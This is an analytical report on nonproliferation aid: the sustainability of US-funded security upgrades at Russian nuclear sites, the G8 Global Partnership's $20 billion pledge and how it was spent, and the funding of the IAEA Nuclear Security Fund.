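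The department and Rosatom also disagreed over video cameras. In 2001 GAO had asked for a way to monitor the new systems over the long term, and the department chose cameras that would let Russian officials check whether guards were awake and staff were following the rules. In 2002 it bought the cameras for Rosatom's sites before Rosatom had agreed to have them. Rosatom refused, and by the end of 2006 the department had paid about $270,000 to store and maintain 367 cameras and other equipment. It did install the system at five sites that Rosatom did not control.

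GAO's auditors had similar trouble when they arrived in Russia in 2006. Rosatom barred them from all its facilities because their names were not on a list of 185 approved Americans. They instead visited four civilian research institutes, some of which were among the easier sites to get into. Much of what outsiders know about the condition of the equipment therefore comes from sites that held relatively little material.

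### What a site needs after the donor leaves

Sustainability means that the recipient is able and willing to run and replace the donor's equipment after the funding ends. A camera needs electricity, spare parts, a technician, and a guard who watches the screen and responds to what appears on it. After ten or fifteen years it needs replacing. The Energy Department's guidelines, issued in draft in 2004 and in final form in December 2006, divided these needs into seven elements, which its teams used to judge each site.

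| Element | What the assessors looked for |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Named people responsible for security, with a plan and a budget |
| Written procedures | Instructions for every key task, in line with Russian regulations |
| Trained staff | A list of the training each job requires, and retraining after mistakes |
| Cost analysis | A figure for running the system and for replacing it when it wears out |
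| Maintenance | A repair schedule, a supply of spare parts and regular calibration of instruments |
| Testing | Regular tests of whether the system works, and evidence that the site fixes faults |
| Control of changes | A check, before the site alters a building or a process, that security will not suffer |

Besides its work at individual sites, the department ran projects to help Russia write national regulations, train inspectors to enforce them, and encourage what specialists call a security culture, in which staff take the rules seriously even when nobody is watching. It was allowed to give Russian guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but not weapons, ammunition or wages, so from the beginning the response to any alarm depended on guards whom Russia had to pay.

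In 2002 Congress told the department to help Russia build a system that Russia alone would support by 1 January 2013. The department planned to assess every site, agree with the Russians on what was still missing, and gradually shift the costs to Russia. It expected to spend $438 million on this between 2007 and 2013, equal to more than a third of the roughly $1.2 billion it had already spent on upgrades at sites with material or warheads. The two departments also paid for regional centres to train staff and repair equipment.

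### The warning of 1998 to 2002

At one site, which GAO does not name, equipment had already deteriorated without such preparation. The Energy Department finished its upgrades there in 1998 and had no specific plan for keeping the equipment working. Russia then kept American staff away from 1999 until September 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it.

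The case is strong evidence that new equipment can fail within four years if nobody has arranged to maintain it. It is weaker evidence about a later handover, because those four years followed the collapse of the rouble, when Russian institutes had little money, and because the department drew up its seven elements partly to prevent similar failures.

By 2006 Russia as a whole could afford the upkeep. That September the deputy head of Rosatom announced that it no longer needed American assistance and that paying for its own projects was easier. But officials at three of the four institutes that GAO visited worried about maintaining the equipment once American support ended, and some institutes received no regular state money for maintenance. Both accounts may well have been accurate, since a government with enough money does not necessarily pass it on to a research institute with a small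 reactor.

Certification was another obstacle. Russian law required security equipment to be certified before a nuclear site could use it, and the state might refuse to pay for the upkeep of anything uncertified. In 2007, American-supplied instruments for measuring nuclear material were still uncertified at eight sites. The department considered certification Russia's responsibility but failed to persuade Russia to pay for it, and in some cases covered the cost itself.

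Bunn, who studied the programme at Harvard, told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that the United States would lose its large investment if recipient countries did not provide the resources, organisations and incentives to keep security high after the aid ended. Incentives are the hardest of these to supply from abroad. A donor can buy spare parts, but the director of a Russian institute has to choose a working alarm over a new laboratory, and will usually do so only if an inspector can impose a penalty for a broken alarm.

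### The deadline moves

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) judged that the department was unlikely to meet the 2013 deadline for handing responsibility to Russia, because some sites still lacked defences against both insiders and outside attackers, and the transfer was going slowly. It also questioned how committed Russia's leaders were to the cooperation. Congress extended the deadline to 1 January 2018. In October 2012 the department and Rosatom signed a new plan that listed, building by building, the work remaining up to the end of 2017.

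American officials still knew little about Russia's own spending on security. GAO had recommended that the department get better information, and officials raised the subject regularly, but they told GAO in 2015 that Russia treated the figures as very sensitive and was reluctant to share them. Without those figures, the department could see whether a site had a budget line for security but could not tell whether Russia was planning to replace American money.

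The department's own ratings of Russian sites improved. Its teams rated 25 sites as low, medium or high on each of the seven elements, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared the latest ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with those it had reported in 2010. The number of high ratings rose by about half, and the number of low ones fell by about half. Organisation improved most. These are large changes in a few years, but the public version of the audit gives only the proportions, so a reader cannot tell whether most of the 175 ratings were high or only a few. The teams were also rating the results of their own work.

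When cooperation ended, many sites still had low scores. The most common concerns in the final reports were guard response times, system testing, funding for upkeep, the state of physical barriers, security culture, and the extent of Russian cooperation. Some cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years were obsolete and needed replacing.

### How cooperation ended

When the umbrella agreement lapsed in June 2013, Russia wound down its Defence Ministry's joint work with the United States, according to the Belfer Center's January 2015 commentary *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. The US Energy Department's work at civilian and weapons-complex sites continued under a narrower arrangement. This was based on a 2003 agreement on nuclear environmental projects between Russia and several other countries, and on a US-Russian protocol that gave American staff legal protection.

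In September 2013 the United States and Russia still expected to continue working together, and they signed an agreement on nuclear research that they meant to lead to new projects. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the United States imposed sanctions. At a meeting in Moscow that December, Russian officials told the Americans that they were ending American cooperation with Rosatom and access to its sites. On 16 December the two sides signed a three-page document that ended the work on 1 January 2015, according to UpNorth's *Russia discontinues cooperation with US to secure nuclear materials*, which drew on reporting by the Boston Globe. The Globe made the decision public on 19 January.

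The work that stopped included security upgrades in Russia's closed nuclear cities and at 18 civilian sites. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that joint upgrades at eight Rosatom sites would remain unfinished. A few existing contracts continued, and the Energy Department kept working with Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, on better rules.

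Speaking to PRI (2015), Bunn attributed the decision to pride. He thought that, with relations frozen over Ukraine, it was "no longer politically sustainable in Russia" to present the country as weak and in need of American help. That fits what Rosatom's deputy head had announced eight years earlier. It also means that Russia's readiness to pay, which was the aim of the handover, had become a reason to end it three years early.

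The United States also limited cooperation. From the 2015 fiscal year, Congress largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new nuclear security work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by 2020. From 2017, a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat and the agreement of the secretaries of defence and state. In 2019 the department complained to Congress that the ban prevented it from seeing directly whether past improvements were still working.

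In October 2016 Russia suspended the 2013 research agreement and ended another on converting research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). Suspension is milder than termination, and in 2020 some people GAO interviewed still saw the research agreement as a possible way to resume cooperation.

### What outsiders know about conditions since 2014

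Some of the work was unfinished when American funding ended. The department's records showed that workers at one site had not finished installing several kilometres of new fence with guard towers and sensors. The site planned to finish the job itself, but no American has been able to check whether it did. At another site, Russia dropped a $1 million project to move the guards closer to the material and a $300,000 update of the alarm station's software. The department could not give GAO a complete list of finished and unfinished work, so nobody has published an overall figure.

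The last direct observations of most sites date from 2014 or earlier. For its 2020 audit, GAO asked to interview Russian officials and site managers, and Russia declined. GAO also asked the CIA for information about threats and received none. The Energy Department's views are classified. The public evidence consists of the judgement of officials, laboratory staff and outside specialists who knew the sites in the past, and occasional news of Russian laws and budgets.

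Russian regulations have improved. Since 2014, American work with Rostekhnadzor has supported 11 regulations, including rules on how sites assess their weak points. Whether sites comply is mostly unknown, and the fines for violations are thought to be negligible.

Some of the people GAO interviewed believed, from conversations with Russian colleagues, that sites were getting enough money for security, while others doubted that Russia had replaced the American funding. They broadly agreed that funding varies from site to site, and one specialist thought that institutes with their own income, for example from medical isotopes, could afford more. A few feared that managers would cut security first in a recession because it earns nothing.

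The six independent specialists whom GAO consulted expected defences against outsiders to have lasted better than those against insiders. Fences and guards are visible, and Russian managers have always valued them. Protection against employees depends on careful records and on treating trusted colleagues as possible thieves, and Russian rules did not require enough of it when cooperation ended. One specialist pointed out that the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may make theft by employees less likely for now. If so, Russia has partly returned to the Soviet method, which failed once the state weakened.

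The absence of reported thefts does not settle the question either, because it could mean that the alarms work or that nobody has checked the inventory records. A seizure of stolen material does not show whether the theft happened before or after the upgrades. In January 2007, for example, the press reported that police in Georgia had seized about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium from a Russian who was trying to sell it.

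### Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine

Other former Soviet states received the same kind of equipment from the same programme, and American staff could visit most of them for longer. Belarus is the closest to a test of what happens when a donor leaves. Between April 1994 and December 1997, the Energy Department upgraded two buildings at the Sosny research centre. American sanctions then stopped further work. When a team returned in June 2003, it found several weaknesses that needed immediate attention. The State Department set aside $1.85 million for new designs and upgrades, about half of what the Energy Department spent in Belarus up to 2006. Belarus then suspended the project, and by early 2007 nobody had spent any of the new money.

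The first phase may never have covered some of the weaknesses at Sosny, so the case does not prove that the equipment had decayed. Still, in both cases where the Americans returned after more than three years away, they found security that needed urgent work.

Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no such gap. The department had finished upgrades at four sites in Kazakhstan by the end of 1998, and in 2007 it was still planning to supply three of them with training, extended warranties or spare parts. The fourth no longer held highly enriched uranium, because the fuel had been removed in 2002. The programme had equipped three Ukrainian research institutes by January 1999, and the department was still paying for warranties and training there in 2007. By then Kazakhstan had received $45.3 million and Ukraine $37.7 million.

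No one reported a collapse like the one in Russia at any of these sites. This suggests that steady, fairly cheap support keeps equipment working, but it doesn't show that Kazakhstan or Ukraine could have maintained the equipment alone, because neither had to. Russia took control of one of the three Ukrainian institutes, in Sevastopol, along with the rest of Crimea in 2014.

American experts started work at the Kyiv institute in December 1993, but Ukraine still had no settled date for taking over the costs when Russia invaded in 2022. Congress then provided another $161.3 million for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to respond to the war. GAO's *Ukraine*, an audit of that spending, reports that the history of American nuclear security aid there had raised questions about the department's plans for handing the work over to Ukrainian organisations, and that the department still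 needed to formalise those plans.

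## Did the G8 deliver the $20 billion it promised in 2002?

By 2005 governments had pledged about $19 billion of the $20 billion, and by 2007, halfway through the ten years, they had spent about $7.9 billion. A quarter of that was Russia's spending on its own weapons. Nobody seems to have published a final account for 2012, so it is uncertain whether governments spent the remaining $12 billion.

### Ten plus ten over ten

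In June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September, the G8 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and committed themselves "to raise up to $20 billion" over ten years. The United States was to provide $10 billion and the other seven members, including Russia, another $10 billion, which officials shortened to "10 plus 10 over 10". The $20 billion was a ceiling, and each government named its own amount. The Arms Control Association's *Kananaskis at Five*, a 2007 review by Paul Walker and Maria Amodio of the environmental group Global Green USA, lists the partnership's four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material and finding civilian work for weapons scientists.

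The pledges in the table and the comparison with national income come from *The G-8 Global Partnership* (2005), testimony to a committee of Congress by Michèle Flournoy, who worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The last column comes from Walker and Amodio.

| Donor | Pledge | Yearly pledge per $10,000 of GDP | Share of pledge spent by 2007 |
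|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion | $0.96 | Under half |
| Russia | $2 billion | $1.48 | All |
| Germany | Up to $1.5 billion | $0.69 | Under half |
| Italy | $1.3 billion | $0.90 | About 3% |
| European Union | $1.3 billion | – | Over half |
| France | $971 million | $0.63 | About 14% |
| Canada | $800 million | $0.87 | Under half |
| United Kingdom | $750 million | $0.49 | Under half |
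| Japan | $200 million | $0.06 | Under half |
| Nine smaller donors | About $230 million | – | Varied |

An even split with the United States was roughly fair. On Flournoy's figures, the combined economies of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom were about as large as the American one, so $10 billion from the six would have been about the same burden relative to the size of their economies. They pledged $5.5 billion. Japan accounts for much of the gap, since at the American rate it would have pledged about $3 billion. The four European countries contributed somewhat more than the table suggests, because they also paid through the EU budget. Pledges from Russia, the EU and smaller donors brought the total from outside the United States to about $9 billion.

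The American half was not new money. According to Flournoy, the United States had spent about $1 billion a year on this work since 2000, and its $10 billion pledge would continue that rate until 2012. She found this alarming because President Bush had often called terrorists with weapons of mass destruction the greatest threat to the country. If Russia's $2 billion is also excluded, Kananaskis added at most about $7 billion of foreign money over ten years.

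Some of that $7 billion also continued older work or had little to do with weapons. The Global Partnership Working Group's *GPWG Annual Report 2005*, in which donors listed their projects, includes EU grants that date from 2000. Of the €777 million that the EU had committed by June 2005, €474 million was for making nuclear power stations in four former Soviet states safer, which is worthwhile but does not prevent the theft of plutonium. However, Flournoy judged that most of the German, Italian and EU pledges went beyond what the donors had planned before 2002, and Canada had started from almost nothing.

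### Why the money was slow to arrive

A pledge is a promise, a commitment allots money to a named project, and a disbursement is the payment. The next table adds up the projects that five donors listed in the 2005 report.

| Donor | Pledged | Committed | Disbursed | Position at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$363 million | C$82 million | May 2005 |
| European Union | €1 billion | €777 million | €282 million | June 2005 |
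| Germany | Up to $1.5 billion | €264 million, including €67 million for 2005 | €150 million | December 2004 |
| Norway | €100 million | €36.5 million | €35 million | June 2005 |
| Japan | $200 million | ¥854 million (about $8 million) | ¥794 million (about $7 million) | July 2005 |

Part of the gap between pledges and payments was normal, because a careful donor pays as the work is done. Canada set aside C$120 million to scrap 12 submarines. By the spring of 2005 it had signed C$56 million of arrangements with the Russian shipyard and paid C$10.7 million, and the yard had removed the fuel from three boats and dismantled two. Low spending in the third year therefore does not mean that a government has broken its promise.

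Most Italian and French projects could not start without a treaty. Italy signed agreements with Russia on submarines and chemical weapons in November 2003. By mid-2005 only the lower house of Italy's parliament had approved the submarine agreement, and officials were still adjusting the text on chemical weapons. Walker and Amodio attribute the delay to Italy's budget deficit and a disagreement over liability. By 2007 Italy had spent roughly $40 million of its pledge. France signed its agreement on chemical weapons in February 2006, and Russia ratified it that December. France was also waiting for a tax exemption before it put more money into a €30 million upgrade of the Kalinin nuclear power station.

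Flournoy attributed the Italian and French delays to a lack of leadership, sluggish negotiations and cumbersome ratification at home. Russia was also slow, because it was reorganising its government while dealing with more than a dozen donors, and each draft agreement needed the approval of several ministries. A donor could avoid some of these delays by using another country's agreement with Russia, as Canada did when it paid for an 18-kilometre railway to the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye under Britain's agreement.

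A dispute over liability blocked the largest sum. The United States, Russia and other donors planned to spend $2 billion on making 34 tonnes of Russian weapons plutonium unusable in bombs. From 2003 the work was almost at a standstill because Washington and Moscow could not agree on who would be responsible after an accident. The United States wanted complete protection from claims, whereas Russia wanted an exception for deliberate acts by a foreign government or its contractor. Most European donors accepted Russia's terms. Leonard Spector of the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies testified in *The G-8 Global Partnership and the Gleneagles Summit* (2005) that the United States had recently accepted them too, but Russian negotiators were still refusing to sign. Canada had set aside C$65 million for the plan and France €70 million, and neither could spend the money.

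Spector also doubted how much the plan would achieve. It would have locked about two tonnes of plutonium a year into highly radioactive spent fuel, while Russia was extracting nearly as much from the spent fuel of its civilian reactors. The Partnership had no programme to persuade Russia to stop. Britain and France, which were helping to pay for the plan, were also separating plutonium at home.

Donors also insisted on seeing the work they paid for. The dispute over access that kept Americans out of Russian weapons plants also delayed Japanese aid for dismantling submarines, even though shipyards are less secret than warhead factories.

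### What counts as paid

The total pledged depends on the exchange rate. The G8 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether governments keep their summit promises. Its *2006 Final St. Petersburg Compliance Report* puts the combined pledges of the eight countries and the EU at $17.8 billion at 2002 exchange rates and $19.5 billion at 2006 rates. Because the dollar had fallen, the Partnership moved $1.7 billion closer to its target without any donor promising more. Both totals are slightly too high because the report lists France's pledge as €1 billion and France reported €750 million.

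Russian and Western officials also counted different things. Natalia Kalinina, a Russian audit official, said that foreign partners had provided $298 million of the $1.65 billion they had pledged for destroying chemical weapons, or 18%. Walker and Amodio put the donors' contribution at $2.1 billion, seven times as much. They explain that donors kept control of most of the money by paying it to contractors from their own countries, while Russian officials counted only what passed through Russian ministries. But the Western figure is generous, because the amounts they give for individual donors add up to only about $1.4 billion, and more than $1 billion of that is money the US Congress had appropriated but not necessarily spent.

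The $7.9 billion total for 2007 includes a little over $2 billion that Russia spent on its own programmes. The Kananaskis formula allowed this because Russia was one of the seven countries meant to match the American $10 billion. Halfway through the pledge period, the other donors had spent about a third of what they had promised. Valery Biryukov, the Russian diplomat responsible for the Partnership, complained that the aid arrived "in unpredictable ways", which made it hard to plan a plant that takes years to build.

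The G8 Research Group's assessment was more favorable. It gave each member +1 for full compliance with the promise or 0 for work in progress, and the average was +0.55. Japan made the smallest pledge in the G8 and received +1, while the United States made the largest and received 0. The scores reflect whether a government had taken new steps since the previous summit, so they are of little use for comparing how much each one paid.

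No similar breakdown appears to exist for 2012. The Global Partnership's website lists the destruction of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons among the results of its first decade, but gives no total for spending. It also dates the destruction too early, since Russia did not finish destroying its stock until 2017. By December 2009 Russia had destroyed 45%, according to *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction*, a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Sam Nunn co-founded.

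Flournoy put US spending from 1992 to 2002 at about $7 billion, and the Congressional Research Service put the total for the former Soviet Union at more than $13 billion by 2012. The difference suggests that the US spent roughly $6 billion or more there during the Partnership's decade. The rest of the $10 billion American share may have gone to other regions, or the two sources may have counted different programmes.

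### Submarines or fissile material

The donors and their critics also disagreed about what to fund. Russia asked the donors to concentrate on chemical weapons and general-purpose nuclear submarines, which do not carry long-range nuclear missiles, while critics in Washington wanted fissile material and dangerous germs secured first.

To scrap a nuclear submarine, workers bring it to a shipyard by tug or floating platform and remove the spent fuel from the reactor. They then cut up the hull and seal the reactor compartment, which stays radioactive and needs a store of its own. Germany paid for such a store at Saida Bay in northern Russia, with room for 120 compartments. Workers finished the first stage of the €125 million project in August 2006.

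Russia had retired about 198 nuclear submarines by the end of 2006 and had scrapped 148 of them. Many of the others had been moored for years in the White Sea, the Barents Sea and the Sea of Japan, and some were leaking. Walker saw several rusting at the dock in Severodvinsk in June 2007. An accident or a leak would have harmed Russia's northern and Pacific coasts, and perhaps the waters of Norway and Japan, which both paid to dismantle submarines. Some of the submarines' fuel may also have contained highly enriched uranium, as Spector acknowledged, so it was right to store it securely.

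Spector nevertheless argued that dismantling these submarines did little for the Partnership's main purpose, keeping weapons and materials away from terrorists and hostile states. A submarine reactor is harder to steal than a few kilograms of plutonium. Flournoy thought that the dismantling might be taking money from more urgent work when only 46% of Russia's nuclear material and warheads had received any security upgrade. She accepted that it made some sense for Americans to do the sensitive work while Europeans and Japanese paid for submarines and chemical weapons, but she wanted the others to do much more for nuclear security.

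The budgets support her account. By the end of 2004 Germany had committed €84 million to submarines and their storage, with another €67 million to come in 2005, but only €31.5 million to security at nuclear sites. Canada had committed C$120 million to submarines and had not yet put any money into its own projects to protect Russian nuclear buildings. Biological work received even less. William Potter, the director of Spector's centre, found that France had set aside €5 million of its €750 million pledge for biological work, and that Britain had spent £20,000 on it in its first year.

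It is less clear that the submarine money could have gone to securing fissile material. Russia was keeping Americans out of most buildings in its weapons complex, and it never let any foreigner into its military biological sites. A European government that refused to pay for submarines might have just spent less. But Germany got the agreements it needed to install security equipment at nuclear cities, research institutes and warhead stores, and had spent €20 million on this by the end of 2004. Other donors could probably have tried harder.

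The critics could also have asked how much difference the aid made. According to an official progress report of June 2007, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), 69 submarines had been dismantled since 2002, 21 of them with foreign help and 48 without. At the Russian estimate of $7 million a boat, the 21 cost about $147 million. Russia was scrapping about 18 boats a year, so if it was short of money, the aid brought the work forward by about a year. If the yards were already working at full speed, the aid mostly saved Russia money.

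### The Partnership after 2012

According to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*, American officials began lobbying for a second "10 plus 10 over 10" pledge before the 2007 Heiligendamm summit. Germany, the host, reportedly resisted because it wanted the summit to focus on economic growth and poorer countries. The leaders renewed the Partnership at Deauville in 2011. NTI reports that they also pledged to raise $20 billion over the next decade. But the shares it lists include $10 billion from the United States and $2 billion from Russia, the same as in 2002, so they may be the old pledges restated.

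On 24 March 2014, the leaders of the other seven countries expelled Russia from the G8 after it annexed Crimea. The Partnership became a G7 initiative without the country it had been set up to help. It survived because it had already extended its work to the whole world in 2008. After 2014 it gave more attention to biological security. *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, a project page from the London research institute Chatham House, lists biological risks in Africa, less use of highly enriched uranium and help for Ukraine as priorities added in or after 2021.

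The Partnership now has 31 members and still has no common fund. Its working group, which has four specialist sub-groups, meets twice a year under the country that chairs the G7. Governments that need help describe projects, and members decide whether to pay for them, a process members call matchmaking. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *MoD initiates international projects to enhance nuclear and radiological security* describes one such meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, where a Ukrainian colonel presented the ministry's proposals to donors.

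Each year the members list their projects, and the Global Partnership's *GP Annex* gives the totals.

| Year | Projects | Value | Members that reported projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | $1.1 billion | 18 |
| 2019 | 182 | $534 million | – |
| 2020 | 245 | $669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | $477 million | 10 |
| 2022 | 282 | $2.1 billion | 17 |
| 2023 | 319 | $2.0 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | $1.92 billion | 18 |
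| 2025 | 344 | $3.13 billion | 15 |

The value of reported projects has averaged about $2.3 billion a year since 2022, more than the $2 billion a year that the Kananaskis target implied, before allowing for inflation. The comparison is not exact, because a project's value is not necessarily what the donor paid that year, and a multi-year project may be counted more than once. The number of members that report also varies. Fewer than half reported in 2025, yet that year's total was the highest of the eight years, so a few donors must account for most of it.

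Nearly half of the Global Partnership's 344 projects in 2025 concerned nuclear and radiological security (Davenport, 2026, *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*). These included protecting Ukrainian nuclear plants and training police to counter smuggling. More than 100 projects dealt with biological threats and 56 with chemical threats, including the search for undeclared chemical weapons in Syria.

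Canada, which held the presidency that year, set up a coordination unit to help each new presidency continue the last one's work, because the chair changes every January and much of the experience is lost. Members also adopted a strategy on technologies such as gene editing, artificial intelligence and drones. France took over in 2026, aiming to strengthen governance, recruit new members and increase publicity.

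The Partnership also commissioned its first independent evaluation, which Chatham House completed in February 2026. According to the Partnership's summary, the evaluation found that the Partnership had been decisive in reducing the risks it was created to address. It also found that some members hardly take part, that funding and leadership depend on a few countries and individuals, and that outsiders see the Partnership as a Western club. Canada and Britain, two active members, paid for the study, which looked closely at how the Partnership works but examined only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. The criticisms are therefore more persuasive than the praise, especially since the sponsors had little reason to want criticism.

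### The Chernobyl appeal of 2026

The G7 tried a different way of raising money after a Russian drone hit the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 14 February 2025. The strike damaged the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that encloses the reactor destroyed in 1986. This compromised the arch's ability to keep radioactive material in and to allow workers to dismantle the reactor. In June 2026 the G7 leaders and their partners agreed to fund the repairs.

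At a conference in Paris on 9 November, 14 countries and international organisations pledged €303 million to an account managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD, 2026). The donors included the United States, the EU, Canada, France, Germany and Britain. Greece, Moldova and the Netherlands said they would announce pledges in the coming months. The bank expects the full scale of the repairs to become clear only as engineers work out the details, so nobody can yet say how much of the final cost the pledges will cover.

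The G8 announced a total in 2002 and then looked for projects country by country. In 2026 donors were asked to pay for one damaged building through one bank, so they don't each need a separate agreement with Ukraine. Canada's experience suggests that donors can pay faster this way. In 2003–04 it paid C$32 million in full into an EBRD fund for nuclear clean-up in north-west Russia, but a year later it had paid out only 9% of its own budget for dismantling Russian submarines.

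However, money can remain unspent in the fund after the donor has paid. By June 2005 the EU had recorded €20 million as spent on the same clean-up fund, although work on its share had not started and the projects had not been chosen. Delay would be harmful at Chernobyl because the damaged cladding will eventually expose the arch's steel frame to corrosion.

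## How does the IAEA Nuclear Security Fund raise and spend its money?

The Nuclear Security Fund collects donations from about twenty governments a year and spends them on training, advice and equipment for states that ask for help. It spent €33 million in 2024 and still held €67 million at the end of the year, but the IAEA could not pay for some of the work its members wanted because donors had reserved most of the money for other purposes.

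### How a state gets help

A government that wants help first assesses its own security by filling in a questionnaire, now on a secure website instead of on paper. It uses the answers to decide which weaknesses matter most and, later, to see whether they have improved.

Its officials and IAEA staff then agree on an Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan, which the Agency used to call a support plan. The plan sets out what the country needs and in what order, and the Agency uses it to decide what help to offer. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), 93 states had approved plans at the end of 2024, eight more than in 2019, and another 17 plans were awaiting acceptance by the state. The Agency schedules a review of each plan every three or four years, but only 16 states updated theirs in 2024, and about as many did in each of the previous two years. At that rate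 the average plan would go almost six years without an update, although some reviews may have found nothing to change.

A state may also invite a team of specialists. The best-known missions are those of the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which sends experts from the Agency and other countries to examine how the host guards its nuclear material and suggest improvements. The Agency carried out 108 missions of this kind in 63 countries between the mid-1990s and the end of 2024. By then it had also sent 88 missions to advise on finding lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material, and 13 to advise on regulation.

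The physical protection teams visited the United States, Japan, Romania, the Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Zimbabwe in 2024. Because rich countries invite the same teams, a poorer country can invite them without admitting to any special weakness. American offers to Russia in the 1990s lacked this advantage because they singled out one country's worst-protected sites.

According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the agency publishes a press release about each physical protection mission, within the limits of its confidentiality agreements with the host. Outsiders therefore learn that a team went, but little about what it found. This secrecy is useful because few governments would invite inspectors who might publish their weak points, but it also means that the number of missions is no evidence that any site has become harder to rob. For Russia, the public at least has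 American auditors' summaries of how well sites could maintain their equipment.

After the plan and any mission, the Agency runs courses, sends experts, improves physical protection, and lends or gives equipment. In the year to June 2025 it also helped 13 countries, including Fiji and Yemen, write laws and regulations on nuclear security. In 2024 the states with plans most often named physical protection as their top need, particularly for radioactive material and anything nuclear in transit.

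No state has to take any of these steps, so a government that guards its uranium badly and wants no foreign attention can decline. Iran's delegation told the Agency's Board that responsibility for nuclear security "rests exclusively with each State", while the Agency must help those who ask (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Even binding duties depend on the goodwill of the state concerned. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, requires its parties to tell the Agency which laws they use to carry it out. At the end of 2024, 84 of the 165 parties had done so.

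### Who gives, and how much

Since 2002, 48 of the Agency's roughly 180 member states have contributed to the Fund. In 2024 the donors were 21 states, the European Union and 16 private or other non-governmental organisations. Individual states' contributions range from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million, according to the IAEA's web page *Contributions*. The EU has given nearly €67 million to the Agency's nuclear security work since 2003, or just under €3 million a year, according to its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026).

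Non-governmental donors have mattered little so far. Most were organisations that paid for exhibition space at IAEA conferences, though some pledged equipment when the IAEA built its training centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

One strength of the Fund is that rival governments contribute to it. Russia and the United States both did so in 2023, nine years after Russia ended most American work at its nuclear sites. China and Pakistan contributed in both 2023 and 2024, although Russia does not appear among the 2024 donors. Rivals can pay into the same fund without letting each other's staff into their buildings, whereas a bilateral programme requires the two governments to work together.

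The table shows the Fund's recent finances. An allotment is the money the Agency sets aside for projects in a given year. The spending figures for 2020 to 2023 are estimates, calculated by multiplying the allotment by the percentage the Agency reports.

| Year | Allotment | Spending as share of allotment | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €28 million | – | – |
| 2020 | €94 million | 16% | about €15 million |
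| 2021 | €23 million | 107% | about €25 million |
| 2022 | €20 million | 135% | about €27 million |
| 2023 | €48 million | 67% | about €32 million |
| 2024 | €28 million | 116% | €33 million |

Allotments vary widely, and the one for 2020 was almost five times the one for 2022. Spending has been much steadier. It fell to €15 million in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most meetings, and has risen every year since. The Agency can keep spending steady because it saves money in good years and draws on this reserve in poor ones. At the 2024 rate of spending, the €67 million reserve would last two years.

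In 2024, the fund spent 116% of its allotment. This percentage is a poor measure of efficiency, though the IAEA presents it as one, because it depends mostly on how much donors gave. If the 2024 allotment had been as large as the 2020 one, the same €33 million of work would have been 35% of it. A fund can spend more than its allotment only until its savings run out.

The totals also don't show how much each recipient gets. Divided equally among the 93 states with approved plans, €33 million would be about €350,000 each. By contrast, the US Energy Department had spent some $685 million on upgrades at Russian sites by 2006. The Fund can pay for courses, expert visits and detectors, but not for rebuilding the defences of a large nuclear industry.

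Spending on written guidance more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, spending on education and training rose by over 60%, and spending on nuclear forensics, which traces seized material to its source, rose by almost half. Total spending grew by only about €1 million, so the Agency must have cut back elsewhere. Part of that reduction may be the end of building and equipping costs for the training centre, which opened in October 2023.

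Political attention also affects the Fund's income. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that funding for the Agency's nuclear security office rose consistently because of pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders between 2010 and 2016. Laura Holgate, a former US ambassador to the Agency, thinks nuclear security has gone backwards since. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025), she wrote that this was partly natural because new risks had drawn policymakers' attention and earlier work had permanently reduced many old ones. The Fund's figures show no steady decline after the summits, and its largest recent allotment came four years after the last summit.

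### Money in reserve and work without funds

In 2024 the Agency could use only €3.9 million of its contributions across its nuclear security programme as it saw fit. That was 9% of the total, compared with €2 million, or 8%, in 2023. The rest was earmarked, which means that the donor had named the activity, country or region that it would pay for. (If €3.9 million was 9%, the contributions came to about €43 million, well above the €28 million allotment. Part of the difference may arise because the Agency's accounts record some gifts only after it has finished the work.)

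A Canadian example shows how detailed the conditions can be. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public register, lists a contribution to the Fund with three intended results. The first is to help countries consider security when they decide whether to build small modular reactors, which are smaller than ordinary nuclear power plants. The other two concern the transport of radioactive material and cyberattacks on nuclear sites. The copy of the record in Proposal Forge's *International Atomic Energy Agency Nuclear Security Fund* gives the amount as $4,654,501 and calls for at least six meetings of a working group. Another entry in the register lists money going through the Fund to nuclear facilities in Ukraine.

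Such conditions can leave a fund with idle money and unpaid bills at the same time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that states' plans call for €10 million each for training, physical protection and legal help. Donors give the full €30 million, but they reserve €18 million for training and €9 million for physical protection, leaving only €3 million free.

- Training has €8 million more than it needs.
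- Physical protection is €1 million short and legal help €10 million short, a gap of €11 million.
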